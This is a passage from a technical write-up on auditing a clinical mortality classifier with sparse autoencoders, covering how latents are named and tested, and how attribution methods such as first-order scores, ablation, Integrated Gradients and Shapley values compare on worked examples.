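A latent can get very different names depending on the text used to name it. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, studied Google's general-purpose Gemma 2 models, which have public SAEs. The website Neuronpedia publishes descriptions of these SAEs' latents, based on general text. When Ahsan and Wallace ran MIMIC-III discharge summaries through one of the models, a latent labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" often fired on mentions of aortic and mitral valve replacements. Another, described as relating to highway development, responded to words such as "bypass".

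They had a different language model write new descriptions from clinical text, using ten passages that strongly activated each latent and ten that did not activate it. The vehicle latent's new description was "medical procedures, interventions, or replacements, often involving valves or other devices". Both names fit the text they came from, and the two uses probably share the idea of replacing a part. An auditor should therefore name latents using the kind of notes that the classifier reads. Mu and Chen do this, although all their notes come from one hospital.

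A name can also be accurate but leave out the most important part of what a latent responds to. Ahsan and Wallace found that the latent that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white was about references to African-American ethnicity. In discharge summaries, it also fired on cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds. An auditor who read only the name would have missed these stigmatising associations.

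CAST names each latent from its ten strongest contexts, which makes such omissions more likely. An average latent is active on about 0.8% of tokens, or roughly 3 million tokens in the SAE's training run and about 40 in a 5,000-token discharge summary. The attribution score counts every activation, including weak ones. If the weak activations occur on a different concept, the name describes only part of what the score measures. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling examples from four bands of activation strength.

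### Whether a latent can be named at all

Some latents may have no theme to name. The odd-one-out test described earlier, also called the intruder test, checks for a theme without needing a name. In a study by Wu and colleagues, a physician and a medical scientist trainee identified the odd one out for 49% of the latents from an L1 SAE and 44% of random directions, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

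A second SAE, trained with a different sparsity penalty called SPINE, did better, at 56%, but there were too few sets for even that gap over random directions to be conclusive. Wu and colleagues also gave the test to a medical language model, which could work through thousands of latents. It found the intruder for 46% of the L1 latents, 44% of the SPINE latents and 39% of the random directions. These larger samples make it fairly clear that the SAEs do slightly better than random directions.

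Random directions probably do so well because the snippets that score highest on any direction tend to resemble one another. Experts can also pass the test without being able to name the latent. In one published set, neither expert saw an explicit medical theme, but both still picked the right snippet because it was about a specific part of the body.

### Testing a name on new text

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, treats a description of a latent as a hypothesis about its behaviour. The usual test is to give a person or a language model the description and a new passage, ask whether the latent will fire, and then run the sparse autoencoder on the passage to check the prediction.

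Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, ran this test on SAEs for medical search. They trained the SAEs on a collection of biomedical texts, then had a small medical language model describe the latents and predict when they would fire. The names were informative, but less so on unfamiliar text. For the main SAE, the correlation between predicted and actual firing was 0.44 on new passages from the same collection and between 0.23 and 0.33 on five other medical collections.

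They also replaced each description with a list of the words most typical of the latent's strongest examples. The correlation was again 0.44 on the original collection and similar on the others. Using a fluent sentence, such as those in CAST, instead of keywords made almost no difference here, though the sentence may look more informative.

People did much better on a smaller test. Five medical experts judged 30 passages, and their combined answers were right for 27, with three missed activations and no false alarms. But Bouchacourt and Brison chose the 30 latents from the 60 with the best scores, so the result reflects the quality of the best names rather than typical ones.

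The choice of passages affects how hard the test is. For a latent described as "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a passage about pneumonia or worsening heart failure would be a better test than one about knee surgery, which is easy to rule out. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes such near misses by choosing passages where the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar decoder direction fires. Two language models also test each other's descriptions, using articles that neither model used when writing them.

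Automatic tests can also have shortcuts. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined stored tests of 500 latents on Neuronpedia, in which a language model judges whether the marked words in a passage fit a description. In most passages where the latent fired, its strongest activation was on the middle token. Answering "yes" whenever that token was marked, without reading the description, was right 97.9% of the time, averaged across passages where the latent fired and passages where it did not. The language models that read the descriptions scored 83.8%.

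Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. With randomly placed marks in the passages where the latent was inactive, the rule still scored 88%. Chen found no sign that the language models used this shortcut, although few of the passages could have revealed it. An auditor can guard against the problem by repeating the test with descriptions shuffled between latents. On passages cut at random positions, one scorer's predictions correlated at 0.33 with the real activations when it was given the right descriptions, and at 0.01 with shuffled ones.

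### Whether the latent fires whenever it should

A latent might fire only on passages about palliative care and still miss half of them. Its name would look right for every passage where it fires, but in the notes it missed, its score would be zero even if the classifier had used the concept. Tests that compare active passages with random inactive ones rarely detect this, because few inactive passages contain the concept.

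Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested how reliably latents fire on text similar to the passages that activate them. They showed a language model 15 passages that activated a latent and had the model write ten similar ones. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires. In an SAE with about a million latents, 1,347 of the tested latents scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

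The new passages might have been poor imitations, so people compared them with the originals without knowing which was which. They rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples.

Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. CAST's dictionaries are much smaller and may therefore have higher sensitivity, but Mu and Chen don't report it. Tian and colleagues left out latents that fired rarely, so their figures may not apply to uncommon diagnoses.

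### What clinicians can add

Clinicians can spot a medically odd name, but their approval alone doesn't show that the name is accurate. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked four clinicians to rate 30 labels that a language model had written for latents from models that use intensive-care measurements instead of notes. The clinicians' average ratings were high, between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5, but the weighted kappas, which measure agreement between raters, were only 0.11 to 0.47. When nearly all ratings are high, kappa can be low even if raters differ little, so the low values don't mean that the clinicians disagreed about most labels. The disputed labels tended to name too specific a cause.

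Such ratings measure how plausible a name is. To test its accuracy, clinicians have to predict when the latent will fire, as they did for Bouchacourt and Brison. Mu and Chen publish neither kind of review for CAST, and acknowledge that validation by clinicians would be stronger evidence than agreement between runs.

### Latent 6730

Mu and Chen's main list of influential concepts includes latent 6730 of the TopK SAE, with the name "COPD exacerbation" and the code J44.1. Its average score is +0.15, so it appears to raise the predicted risk of death. That would make clinical sense, because a COPD flare-up can be dangerous.

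The appendix describes the same latent as "Worsening of existing symptoms or emergence of new symptoms". It lists two codes, J44.1 and G70.01. The second stands for a flare-up of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The example text is "temp > 101.5, worsening pain , / drainage", where the slash marks a line break. Neither the description nor the example mentions COPD or the lungs.

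The retrieval step probably explains the codes. "Exacerbation" is the formal medical word for worsening, and the official titles of both codes contain it. If Gemini proposed it as a search term, the search would have returned diseases that have a code for an exacerbation, and Gemini could choose only from those. The main list then kept one of the two codes and named the concept after its disease.

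Fever, worsening pain and drainage from a wound are typical reasons for a patient to call the doctor after going home, and hospitals list these symptoms in discharge instructions. The example passage may therefore be a warning about possible symptoms rather than a record of symptoms the patient had. The latent would then be responding to standard advice, which is closer to an artifact than to a clinical concept.

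One example can't settle which reading is right, but each predicts something different on new text:

| Test passage | If it means COPD exacerbation | If it means worsening symptoms | If it means discharge warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Admitted with a flare-up of COPD" | fires | fires | silent |
| "Leg swelling has worsened since Monday" | silent | fires | silent |
| "Call us if your temperature is above 101.5" | silent | silent | fires |

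An auditor would need many passages of each kind, with varied wording. The latent might also respond to the word "worsening" wherever it appears. It would then not distinguish a patient who got worse from one who was only told what to watch for.

The answer affects what the +0.15 means. If the latent represents COPD, a high score on the note of a patient with healthy lungs is an error worth investigating. If it represents discharge warnings, the hospital could change its predictions of who will die by rewriting its standard advice to patients.

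## Computing each concept's share of a prediction

Mu and Chen report an average score of +0.15 for latent 6730. For each note, the score estimates how far the logit would fall without the latent's contribution. The direct way to measure this drop is to remove the contribution and rerun the rest of the classifier. CAST uses a faster approximation. Other methods define a concept's share differently, and different methods can give the same concept very different scores in the same note.

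### Removing a concept and running the classifier again

Take one latent with decoder direction *d*, and let z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on be its activations at the first, second and third tokens of a note. (Subscripts here count tokens, not latents.) Most of these activations are zero. Exact ablation subtracts the latent's activation times its decoder direction from the hidden state *h* at every token and leaves everything else in place, including the residual. The concept's effect is the original logit minus the new one:

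Δ = s(h₁, h₂, …) − s(h₁ − z₁d, h₂ − z₂d, …)

Here *s* is the logit that the upper layers compute from the hidden states. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) subtracts in the opposite order, defining the effect as the new value minus the original, so a concept that raises the logit has a negative effect in that formula.

In one of their bias experiments, Ahsan and Wallace set a latent to zero and then rebuilt the hidden states with the SAE. This removes the latent's contribution, but it also removes whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, unless that residual is added back. Subtracting only the latent's contribution from the original hidden state avoids mixing the two effects.

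### The first-order score

CAST estimates Δ without removing the latent. To see how, suppose we removed it gradually, subtracting εz₁d from the first hidden state, εz₂d from the second, and so on. At ε = 0 the hidden states are unchanged, and at ε = 1 the latent is gone. Plotting the logit against ε gives a curve.

The gradient gives the slope at the start of this curve. At each token, the gradient *g* is a vector of 768 numbers that measure how fast the logit changes with each number in the hidden state. The dot product g · d is therefore the rate at which the logit rises as the hidden state moves along the latent's decoder direction. Turning the dial moves every hidden state the other way, in proportion to its activation, so the logit starts to fall at the rate

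A = z₁(g₁ · d) + z₂(g₂ · d) + z₃(g₃ · d) + …

If the curve were a straight line, turning the dial to 1 would lower the logit by exactly *A*. *A* is CAST's attribution score. For example, suppose a palliative-care latent is active at two tokens, with activations of 2 and 0.5 and dot products of 0.06 and 0.12. The score is 2 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.18.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this kind of score as a first-order Taylor expansion, which keeps the slope and ignores the curvature. The largest part of the error is usually the next term, which grows with the square of the amount removed. Doubling a latent's activations doubles its score but quadruples that term. The approximation is therefore best for weakly active latents and worst for strongly active ones, which an auditor is more likely to care about. In CAST, the first-order scores still ranked concepts in nearly the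 same order as exact ablation on a small sample of notes.

The score is exact when everything above the SAE is linear. Suppose the classifier averages the hidden states over the note's *n* tokens, takes the dot product with a fixed vector *w* and adds a constant *c*:

s = c + w · (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

The gradient at every token is then w/n, and the score becomes

A = z̄ (w · d)

where z̄ is the latent's average activation in the note. The factor w · d works like a coefficient in a regression: it is the same for every patient, and only z̄ varies. The scores of all the latents, together with the parts that come from the residual and the constants, add up to the logit.

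CAST's upper layers are not linear, so g · d changes from note to note. The same latent can raise one patient's logit and lower another's, even when its activation is the same for both. The scores also need not add up to the logit, unlike the contributions in Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' image classifier, which was designed so that they do.

The same gradient can give the residual a score:

g₁ · r₁ + g₂ · r₂ + g₃ · r₃ + …

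Marks and colleagues include such error terms in their analysis because their SAEs missed between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations. CAST's formula covers only latents, but an auditor could add the residual's score without running the classifier again. If that score is large compared with the scores of the named concepts, the list leaves out much of what drove the prediction.

### What the calculation costs

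Exact ablation needs one forward pass through the upper layers for every latent, plus one for the original note. CAST's standard dictionary has 8,192 latents, so each note takes 8,193 passes. An auditor can skip latents that never fire in the note, but nearly all latents fire at least once in a long discharge summary.

The first-order score needs one forward and one backward pass, however many latents there are. The backward pass computes the gradients at all tokens together, and multiplying them by the matrix of decoder directions gives every latent's dot products. Mu and Chen processed the whole test set in about six minutes on one graphics processor. A backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so exact ablation of every latent would take up to 2,700 times as long as the first-order score, or about eleven days. The actual time would be shorter because the layers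 below the SAE need to run only once per note.

Saving computation matters more when researchers study several layers at once. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) searches nearly 600,000 latents in a small language model, too many to ablate one by one. Its approximation takes two forward passes and one backward pass, with the extra forward pass needed because it compares the input with a second text. CAST needs no second text because it compares each activation with zero.

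An auditor can also combine the two methods by ranking all the latents with the first-order score and then ablating only the top hundred. Ablation corrects the scores of those hundred, but it can't recover a latent that the first-order score wrongly put near zero.

### Sensitivity to a concept in TCAV

The concept activation vectors described earlier come with their own score. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, call the whole method TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". For a concept vector *v* of length 1, they calculate the directional derivative

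S = g · v

where *g* is the gradient of the logit with respect to the layer's activations. *S* is the rate at which the logit rises as the activations move towards the concept.

CAST's score multiplies such a rate by the latent's activation. TCAV leaves the activation out, so *S* can be large in a note that never mentions the concept. For example, a classifier may be very sensitive to palliative care in a healthy young patient's note, because one mention would sharply raise the predicted risk, even though palliative care contributed nothing to that patient's score. *Best of both worlds* (2021) objects that a high directional derivative therefore doesn't measure the concept's role in the decision.

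TCAV then summarises a whole class of inputs by the share with a positive derivative:

TCAV score = (number of inputs in the class with S > 0) / (number of inputs in the class)

If *S* is positive for 900 of 1,000 notes of patients who died, the score is 0.9, whether the typical derivative is 0.001 or 1. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues train the vector repeatedly, typically 500 times, with different random counterexamples. They keep the concept only if the average score differs significantly from 0.5. This checks that the effect has a consistent direction, but the effect can still be too small to matter.

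### Integrated Gradients over latents

Integrated Gradients, introduced earlier as a way to score words, also works on latents. Unlike the first-order score, it doesn't rely only on the slope at the actual note. Suppose every latent starts at zero and all of them rise together to their actual activations, while the residual stays fixed. At a fraction α of the way, let g₁(α) be the gradient at the first token. The latent's score is

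IG = z₁ × (average of g₁(α) · d) + z₂ × (average of g₂(α) · d) + …

with each average taken over α from 0 to 1. With enough steps, the scores of all the latents add up to the difference between the logit of the actual note and the logit with every latent removed.

This property holds only if the latents move together. If only one latent moves and the others stay at their actual values, the result is that latent's exact ablation effect, because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change.

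Marks and colleagues use ten steps, so the calculation takes about ten times as much computation as the first-order score for one layer, and more if the latents come from several layers that feed into one another. They compared both approximations with exact ablation in a six-layer language model. The first-order score was generally accurate, but it underestimated effects in the early layers, where Integrated Gradients did much better. Changes in an early layer pass through more nonlinear layers before reaching the output, so the first-order score will probably become less reliable if an auditor moves the SAE to a layer below 11.

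### Shapley values over concepts

The Shapley value, which SHAP uses to score words, can also score concepts. Let v(S) be the value of a combination *S*, such as the logit when only the concepts in *S* remain in the hidden states. With *m* concepts in total, concept *i* receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every combination *S* that leaves out *i*, and |S| is the number of concepts in *S*. The fraction looks complicated but has a simple meaning. If the concepts join one at a time in random order, it is the probability that exactly the concepts in *S* arrive before *i*. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that *i* makes on arrival.

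Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, apply this idea to concepts under the name ConceptSHAP. They show that it is the only rule with four properties:

- The scores add up to the value of the full set of concepts.
- Two concepts that always add the same amount get the same score.
- A concept that never adds anything gets zero.
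- If the value is a weighted sum of two measures, each score is the same weighted sum of the scores under those measures.

ConceptSHAP divides "completeness" among the concepts, so it explains accuracy over a whole dataset rather than one patient's logit. Completeness measures how much of that accuracy the model keeps when it can use only the concept scores, with 0 for chance accuracy and 1 for the model's full accuracy. *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (2021) criticises ConceptSHAP and similar methods for explaining classes while neglecting individual cases.

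One concept can change predictions more than another and still have a lower ConceptSHAP score. Yeh and colleagues found four concepts in a classifier of film reviews and added phrases typical of each to the test reviews. Phrases for the first concept, such as "wasting my time", cut the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103. Phrases for the second cut it only to 0.364, yet the second concept had the higher ConceptSHAP score, 0.306 against 0.280. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the second concept helps more with mildly negative reviews, which the first one misses. Accuracy would be a particularly poor quantity to divide among the concepts in CAST's task, because so few of the patients die.

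An auditor can keep the Shapley formula and use the patient's logit as the value. Twenty concepts have just over a million combinations, and 8,192 latents have more than any computer could run, so the usual solution is to group latents into a few dozen concepts and sample combinations. With 20 concepts and 200 random orders, that takes about 4,000 forward passes per note. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) also samples combinations to score concepts, but its concepts are words in a prompt, so its method doesn't need access to the model's hidden states.

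### Two cases where the methods disagree

All of these methods except TCAV agree when the classifier is linear and the baseline is zero. Two small examples show what happens when the classifier is nonlinear. In both, the note contains concepts *a* and *b*, each with an activation of 1.

In the first example, the classifier responds only if both concepts are present:

s = 2 · max(0, a + b − 1)

With a = b = 1, the logit is 2. It rises by 2 for each unit of *a*, so the first-order score of *a* is 2. Removing *a* leaves 2 · max(0, 0) = 0, so exact ablation also gives 2. The same holds for *b*. With either method, the scores of *a* and *b* add up to 4, although removing both concepts lowers the logit by only 2.

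The first-order scores overshoot because they omit the constant −1, which isn't a concept but works like a threshold that the concepts must pass. Multiplied by the slope of 2, it accounts for the missing −2. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes the same problem for a unit with a threshold of 10. Just past the threshold, the unit's output is almost zero, but multiplying gradient by input credits the input with slightly more than 10 and the constant with −10.

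In the second example, either concept is enough:

s = 3 · min(1, a + b)

With a = b = 1, the sum is 2, well above the cap of 1. A small change to either concept has no effect, so both first-order scores are 0. Removing either concept alone leaves the logit at 3, so both exact ablation scores are also 0. But removing both lowers the logit from 3 to 0. Shrikumar and colleagues use a network of this form to show that gradients and single removals both miss inputs whose effect has saturated.

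Integrated Gradients raises *a* and *b* together from 0 to 1. In the first example, the slope for each concept is 0 for the first half of the path and 2 for the second, an average of 1. In the second example, it is 3 for the first half and 0 for the second, an average of 1.5.

The Shapley value is a concept's average contribution over the two orders in which the concepts can be added. In the first example, a concept contributes 0 if added first and 2 if added second, so its Shapley value is 1. In the second example, it contributes 3 if added first and 0 if added second, so its Shapley value is 1.5.

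| Method | Scores of a and b in s = 2 · max(0, a + b − 1) | Scores of a and b in s = 3 · min(1, a + b) |
|---|---|---|
| First-order score | 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 |
| Exact ablation of one concept | 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 1 and 1 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Shapley value | 1 and 1 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| *Effect of removing both* | *2* | *3* |

Only Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value divide the total correctly, but their scores don't predict what happens when a single concept is removed. Removing *a* lowers the logit by 2 in the first example and by 0 in the second, though its scores are 1 and 1.5. An auditor needs ablation to find out whether the prediction would change without a concept, and Integrated Gradients or the Shapley value to divide credit among all the concepts.

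Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can also give different shares. For s = a · b² with both concepts at 1, the Shapley value gives each concept a half, while Integrated Gradients gives one third to *a* and two thirds to *b*. Ten steps may also be too few for a curve with a sharp bend. In the first example, Marks and colleagues' ten-point formula would give each concept 0.8 instead of 1.

Adding concepts as well as removing them can detect the second kind of case with less computation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) analyse the same two patterns as logical gates in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Disabling either component reveals its importance when the model needs both, but when either is enough, the way to find them is to disable both and then restore them one at a time. In the second example, restoring *a* alone brings the logit from 0 back to 3.

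The first-order score can also differ from ablation when only one concept is involved. If the logit is s = min(1, 2a) and a = 1, the slope is 0, but removing the concept lowers the logit by 1. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) uses a similar example to argue for measuring slopes along a path.

### Notes that repeat a diagnosis

Discharge summaries often resemble the second example. A patient's metastatic cancer may appear in the admission history, the scan results, the account of the hospital stay and the list of diagnoses. These mentions all describe the same illness, so a well-trained classifier should respond strongly to the first and less to each further one. Once the response has levelled off, each mention looks unimportant.

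How badly this affects a score depends on whether one latent covers all the mentions. Suppose *a* and *b* in the second example are activations of the same latent at two tokens. CAST defines ablation as removing the latent at all tokens together, so exact ablation gives the correct answer of 3. Removing it at one token at a time gives 0 each time. The first-order score is also 0, because it adds up the effects of small changes at separate tokens. In the first example, joint removal gives 2, while the separate removals sum to 4 and the first-order score is also 4.

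If the mentions activate different latents, such as "metastatic disease" and "palliative chemotherapy", even exact ablation of one latent at a time can miss the effect of both. The auditor then has to remove related latents as a group.

CAST's pooling can hide repetition in another way. The classifier averages the hidden states within each chunk of the note and then combines the chunks using attention weights that add up to 1. If one chunk no longer mentions cancer, its weight can move to another chunk that still does.

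Suppose a note has ten chunks and two of them mention metastatic disease. A mention of strength *a* gives its chunk a raw weight of e^(5a) and a value of 3a. The other chunks have a raw weight of 1 and a value of 0, and the logit is the weighted average of the values. With both mentions at full strength, their chunks have 97% of the weight and the logit is 2.92. Removing one mention lowers the logit by only 0.09, because the other mention's chunk then has most of the weight. Removing both lowers it by 2.92.

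In this case the first-order score is more informative than single ablation. It gives each mention about 1.65, because slightly weakening a mention lowers its chunk's value while the chunk keeps nearly half of the weight. The two scores add up to 3.30, which is close to the true joint effect. An approximation can therefore be more useful than ablation even when the two disagree.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe similar redundancy in language models, where backup components become active when another component is disabled. McGrath and colleagues, whom they cite, found that the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect, so ablation showed only about 30% of the original component's contribution.

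### Logit or probability

Mu and Chen score the logit instead of the probability because the probability hardly changes when the classifier is very confident. A small change in the logit changes the probability *p* by about p(1 − p) times as much. For example, adding 0.18 to the logit raises the probability by about 4.5 percentage points for a patient near 50% but by less than 0.2 points for a patient at 99%.

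Within one note, the choice between the probability and logit scales can't change the order of the first-order scores, because switching scales multiplies or divides every score by the same p(1 − p). It does affect averages over many notes, because averages on the probability scale depend mostly on patients whose predicted risk is near 50%, while the logit scale gives those patients no extra weight. For Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, even the order within a note can change, because *p* varies along the integration path or between combinations of concepts.

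*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared logit differences with probabilities in GPT-2 XL, a language model. The last token of a sentence's subject looked much more important relative to other positions when effects were measured with probabilities. The paper also argues that measuring probabilities can fail to reveal components with a negative effect. This is a serious drawback for a mortality model because most patients have a low predicted risk, and a concept that lowers it further barely changes the probability, although it may cut the odds by a quarter.

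Using the logit doesn't prevent saturation elsewhere in the network. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) gradually brightened images from black to their normal intensity and found that an image classifier's scores levelled off, even when measured before their conversion to probabilities. The cap in the second toy example also acts on the logit itself.

### Zero or an average as the baseline

Every score compares the note with some alternative, even when the formula doesn't show it. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that multiplying a gradient by an input implies a baseline of zero. CAST's score multiplies the gradient by the activation, so it compares each latent with its own absence. To compare it with an average activation *m* instead, subtract *m* at every token:

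A = (z₁ − m)(g₁ · d) + (z₂ − m)(g₂ · d) + …

The zero and average baselines can lead to different explanations. Suppose that each unit of "walks independently" lowers the logit by 0.4, and that the average note contains half a unit. In a note with one unit, the concept scores −0.4 against zero and −0.2 against the average. In a note that doesn't mention walking, it scores 0 against zero and +0.2 against the average. Only the average baseline shows that the missing mention raised this patient's predicted risk compared with a typical patient. With a zero baseline, as in CAST, an absent concept can never explain a prediction.

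Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled than zero because zero has no special meaning for an ordinary activation. For an SAE latent, however, zero means that the SAE did not detect the concept at that token. The average is harder to justify at the token level. If a latent for metastatic disease fires on fewer than 1% of tokens, giving every token the latent's average activation would treat the concept as slightly present throughout the note, even at punctuation marks. An average over whole notes, as in the walking example, makes more sense.

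A third option is to take the replacement activations from another text. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend this, because a carefully chosen second text changes one property and keeps the others. For mobility, the second text might describe a patient who can't leave bed. This would probably give a larger score than deleting the mention, because it replaces a good sign with a bad one. Amara and colleagues offer a similar choice for words in a prompt: delete the concept, or replace it with something neutral or with its opposite.

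The baseline also affects how realistic the hidden states are. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, warns that setting activations to zero can produce internal states unlike any the model normally encounters. Removing one latent is a fairly small change, but Integrated Gradients passes through states where every latent is at half strength, and the Shapley value includes states where almost all of them are missing. The classifier was never trained on such states, so its response to them may have little to do with how it classifies real notes. The first-order score avoids this problem because it uses only the actual hidden states.

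### Scores for latents that CAST has already removed

CAST subtracts the contributions of latents suspected of being artifacts before the hidden states reach the upper layers. Its formula still scores these latents, because the SAE computes their activations before the subtraction. For example, if a suppressed "line break" latent has a total activation of 1 and the logit rises by 0.1 for each unit along its decoder direction, its score is +0.1, even though its contribution never reached the upper layers.

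The score estimates the effect of CAST subtracting the latent a second time. To first order, it also estimates how much the logit would rise if CAST put the latent back. Neither is a contribution to the prediction the classifier actually made. An auditor should leave suppressed latents out of the ranking or list them separately under a heading such as "effect if restored".

Even the "effect if restored" should be interpreted with caution. The upper layers were trained on hidden states without these contributions, so training did little to ensure that they would respond sensibly when the contributions are restored.

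The classifier may still use line breaks even when the suppressed "line break" latent is left out of the ranking. Other latents with similar decoder directions may carry some of the same information, and so may the residual, which CAST passes on unchanged. The lower layers may also have copied information about line breaks into the hidden states of neighbouring words, where the "line break" latent doesn't fire and CAST has nothing to subtract.

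## Testing the scores by removing concepts inside the model

An auditor who relies on CAST's fast score needs to know how closely it matches exact ablation and whether removing a latent shows what the classifier relies on. The score can match ablation perfectly and still mislead if ablation itself is misleading.

### How closely the fast score matches ablation

Mu and Chen checked the score on 30 randomly chosen test notes with a predicted probability of death between 0.05 and 0.95. In each note, they took the 100 most active latents and the 100 with the largest scores, which gave about 180 latents per note because the two lists overlap. They removed each latent separately and compared the exact change in the logit with the latent's score.

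| Measure | Average over the 30 notes | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.976 | The order of the latents |
| Pearson correlation | 0.935 | How close the two sets of numbers come to a straight line |
| Mean relative error | 0.38 | The gap between score and exact effect, relative to the size of the effects |

The scores order the latents very well in most of the notes, with a Spearman correlation between 0.970 and 0.986 for the middle half. But Mu and Chen's choice of latents makes a high correlation easier to reach. Each note contributed about 100 latents with large scores and 80 with smaller ones. If half of the large scores are positive and half negative, a method that only sorted latents into "raises the risk", "little effect" and "lowers the risk", and ordered them at random within each class, would already reach about 0.87. The reported 0.976 is clearly better,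 but 0.87 is a fairer baseline than 0.

The sizes of the scores are much less accurate than their order. Both correlations would be 1 even if every score were exactly 38% too high, because multiplying all the scores by the same factor changes neither correlation. If a score of +0.18 in one note were off by 38% of the exact effect, the exact effect could be +0.13 or +0.29, which would raise the odds by 14% or 34%. Averages over many notes will be more accurate if some scores are too high and others too low, but averaging would not remove a consistent error.

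Mu and Chen attribute the error to the curvature that a first-order score leaves out, and write that it has little effect on the order or sign of the scores. The correlations support the claim about order, but Mu and Chen do not report how many latents have the wrong sign.

The check also leaves several cases untested. It excludes patients below 5% and above 95%. Clinicians are especially likely to ask about the patients above 95%, whose notes probably contain several strong signs of a poor prognosis. The classifier's response is most likely to have levelled off for such notes. Mu and Chen removed latents one at a time, so the result doesn't extend to groups. They tested about 180 of 8,192 latents, chosen for high activity or high scores, so nobody knows how often an important latent has a low score and moderate activity.

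The language model, layer and type of sparse autoencoder used for the check are not reported, and a result for layer 11 may not hold for layer 8.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Researchers usually test whether a ranking reflects what a model uses by removing the top-ranked features together. In 2020, DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures for highlighted words. Comprehensiveness is how far the prediction falls when the top-ranked words are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only those words are kept, so lower is better.

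Both depend on how many words count as top-ranked, so researchers average over several cut-offs. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, use a version that removes all *N* features one after another without putting any back. If *s* is the original output and sᵢ the output after *i* removals, the area over the perturbation curve is

AOPC = [(s − s₁) + (s − s₂) + … + (s − s_N)] / N

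Removing the highest-ranked feature first gives comprehensiveness, and removing the lowest-ranked first gives sufficiency. Each score is the average of the total drop after each removal. In a linear model whose four features contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, starting with the largest makes the total drop grow from 0.4 to 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so comprehensiveness is 0.75. Starting with the smallest makes it grow from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, so sufficiency is 0.5.

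The same measures work for concepts if the auditor subtracts latents' contributions instead of deleting words. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for an image classifier and counts how often the predicted class stays the same after ten concepts are removed or only ten are kept. For a mortality classifier, the logit is more informative than the class because many patients' logits are so far from the decision threshold that no small set of concepts would move them across it.

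When testing sufficiency with latents, the auditor must decide whether to keep the residual, a choice that doesn't arise with words. If the auditor keeps 20 latents and the residual, the prediction may stay the same because of the residual, so the test is worth running with and without it. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) has a useful preliminary check, which is to replace the hidden state with its full reconstruction and count how many predictions stay the same. If many of them change, the latents can't fully explain the original predictions, however well the auditor ranks them. The paper also warns that averaging a concept's effect over all inputs undervalues rare concepts. For example, a concept that moves the logit by 0.5 in one note out of a hundred has an average effect of only 0.005.

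### Removing latents from a medical coding model

Wu and colleagues ran this kind of test on PLM-ICD, the coding model whose highlighted stop words they had studied. For each note, they took the most probable code and the tokens that attention highlighted for it, and removed the latents active at those tokens. They then divided the drop in that code's probability by the total change in the probabilities of all other codes, because removing the latents picked out by a precise explanation should affect only the code being explained.

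| What they removed | Fall for the top code | Total change for other codes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 latents at highlighted tokens | 0.837 | 2.568 | 0.326 |
| SPINE latents at highlighted tokens | 0.862 | 2.703 | 0.319 |
| Principal components at highlighted tokens | 0.834 | 2.628 | 0.318 |
| Highlighted tokens as a whole | 0.834 | 2.640 | 0.316 |
| Random directions at highlighted tokens | 0.845 | 387.901 | 0.002 |
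| L1 latents at all tokens | 0.878 | 183.530 | 0.005 |

Wu and colleagues' method beats every alternative, as they conclude, but only slightly. The ratio for L1 latents is only 3% higher than for deleting whole tokens, which needs no SAE. The ratio for principal components, a standard statistical method not designed for sparsity, is almost as close. The table gives no margins of error, so the gap could be partly noise.

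Most of the precision comes from using attention to select tokens. Without that selection, the ratio for the same latents drops from 0.326 to 0.005. The near-tie with removing whole tokens would also be expected if the procedure removes most of the latents active at a token, because little of the hidden state would be left. Either way, the experiment is weak evidence that any particular latent has the right score.

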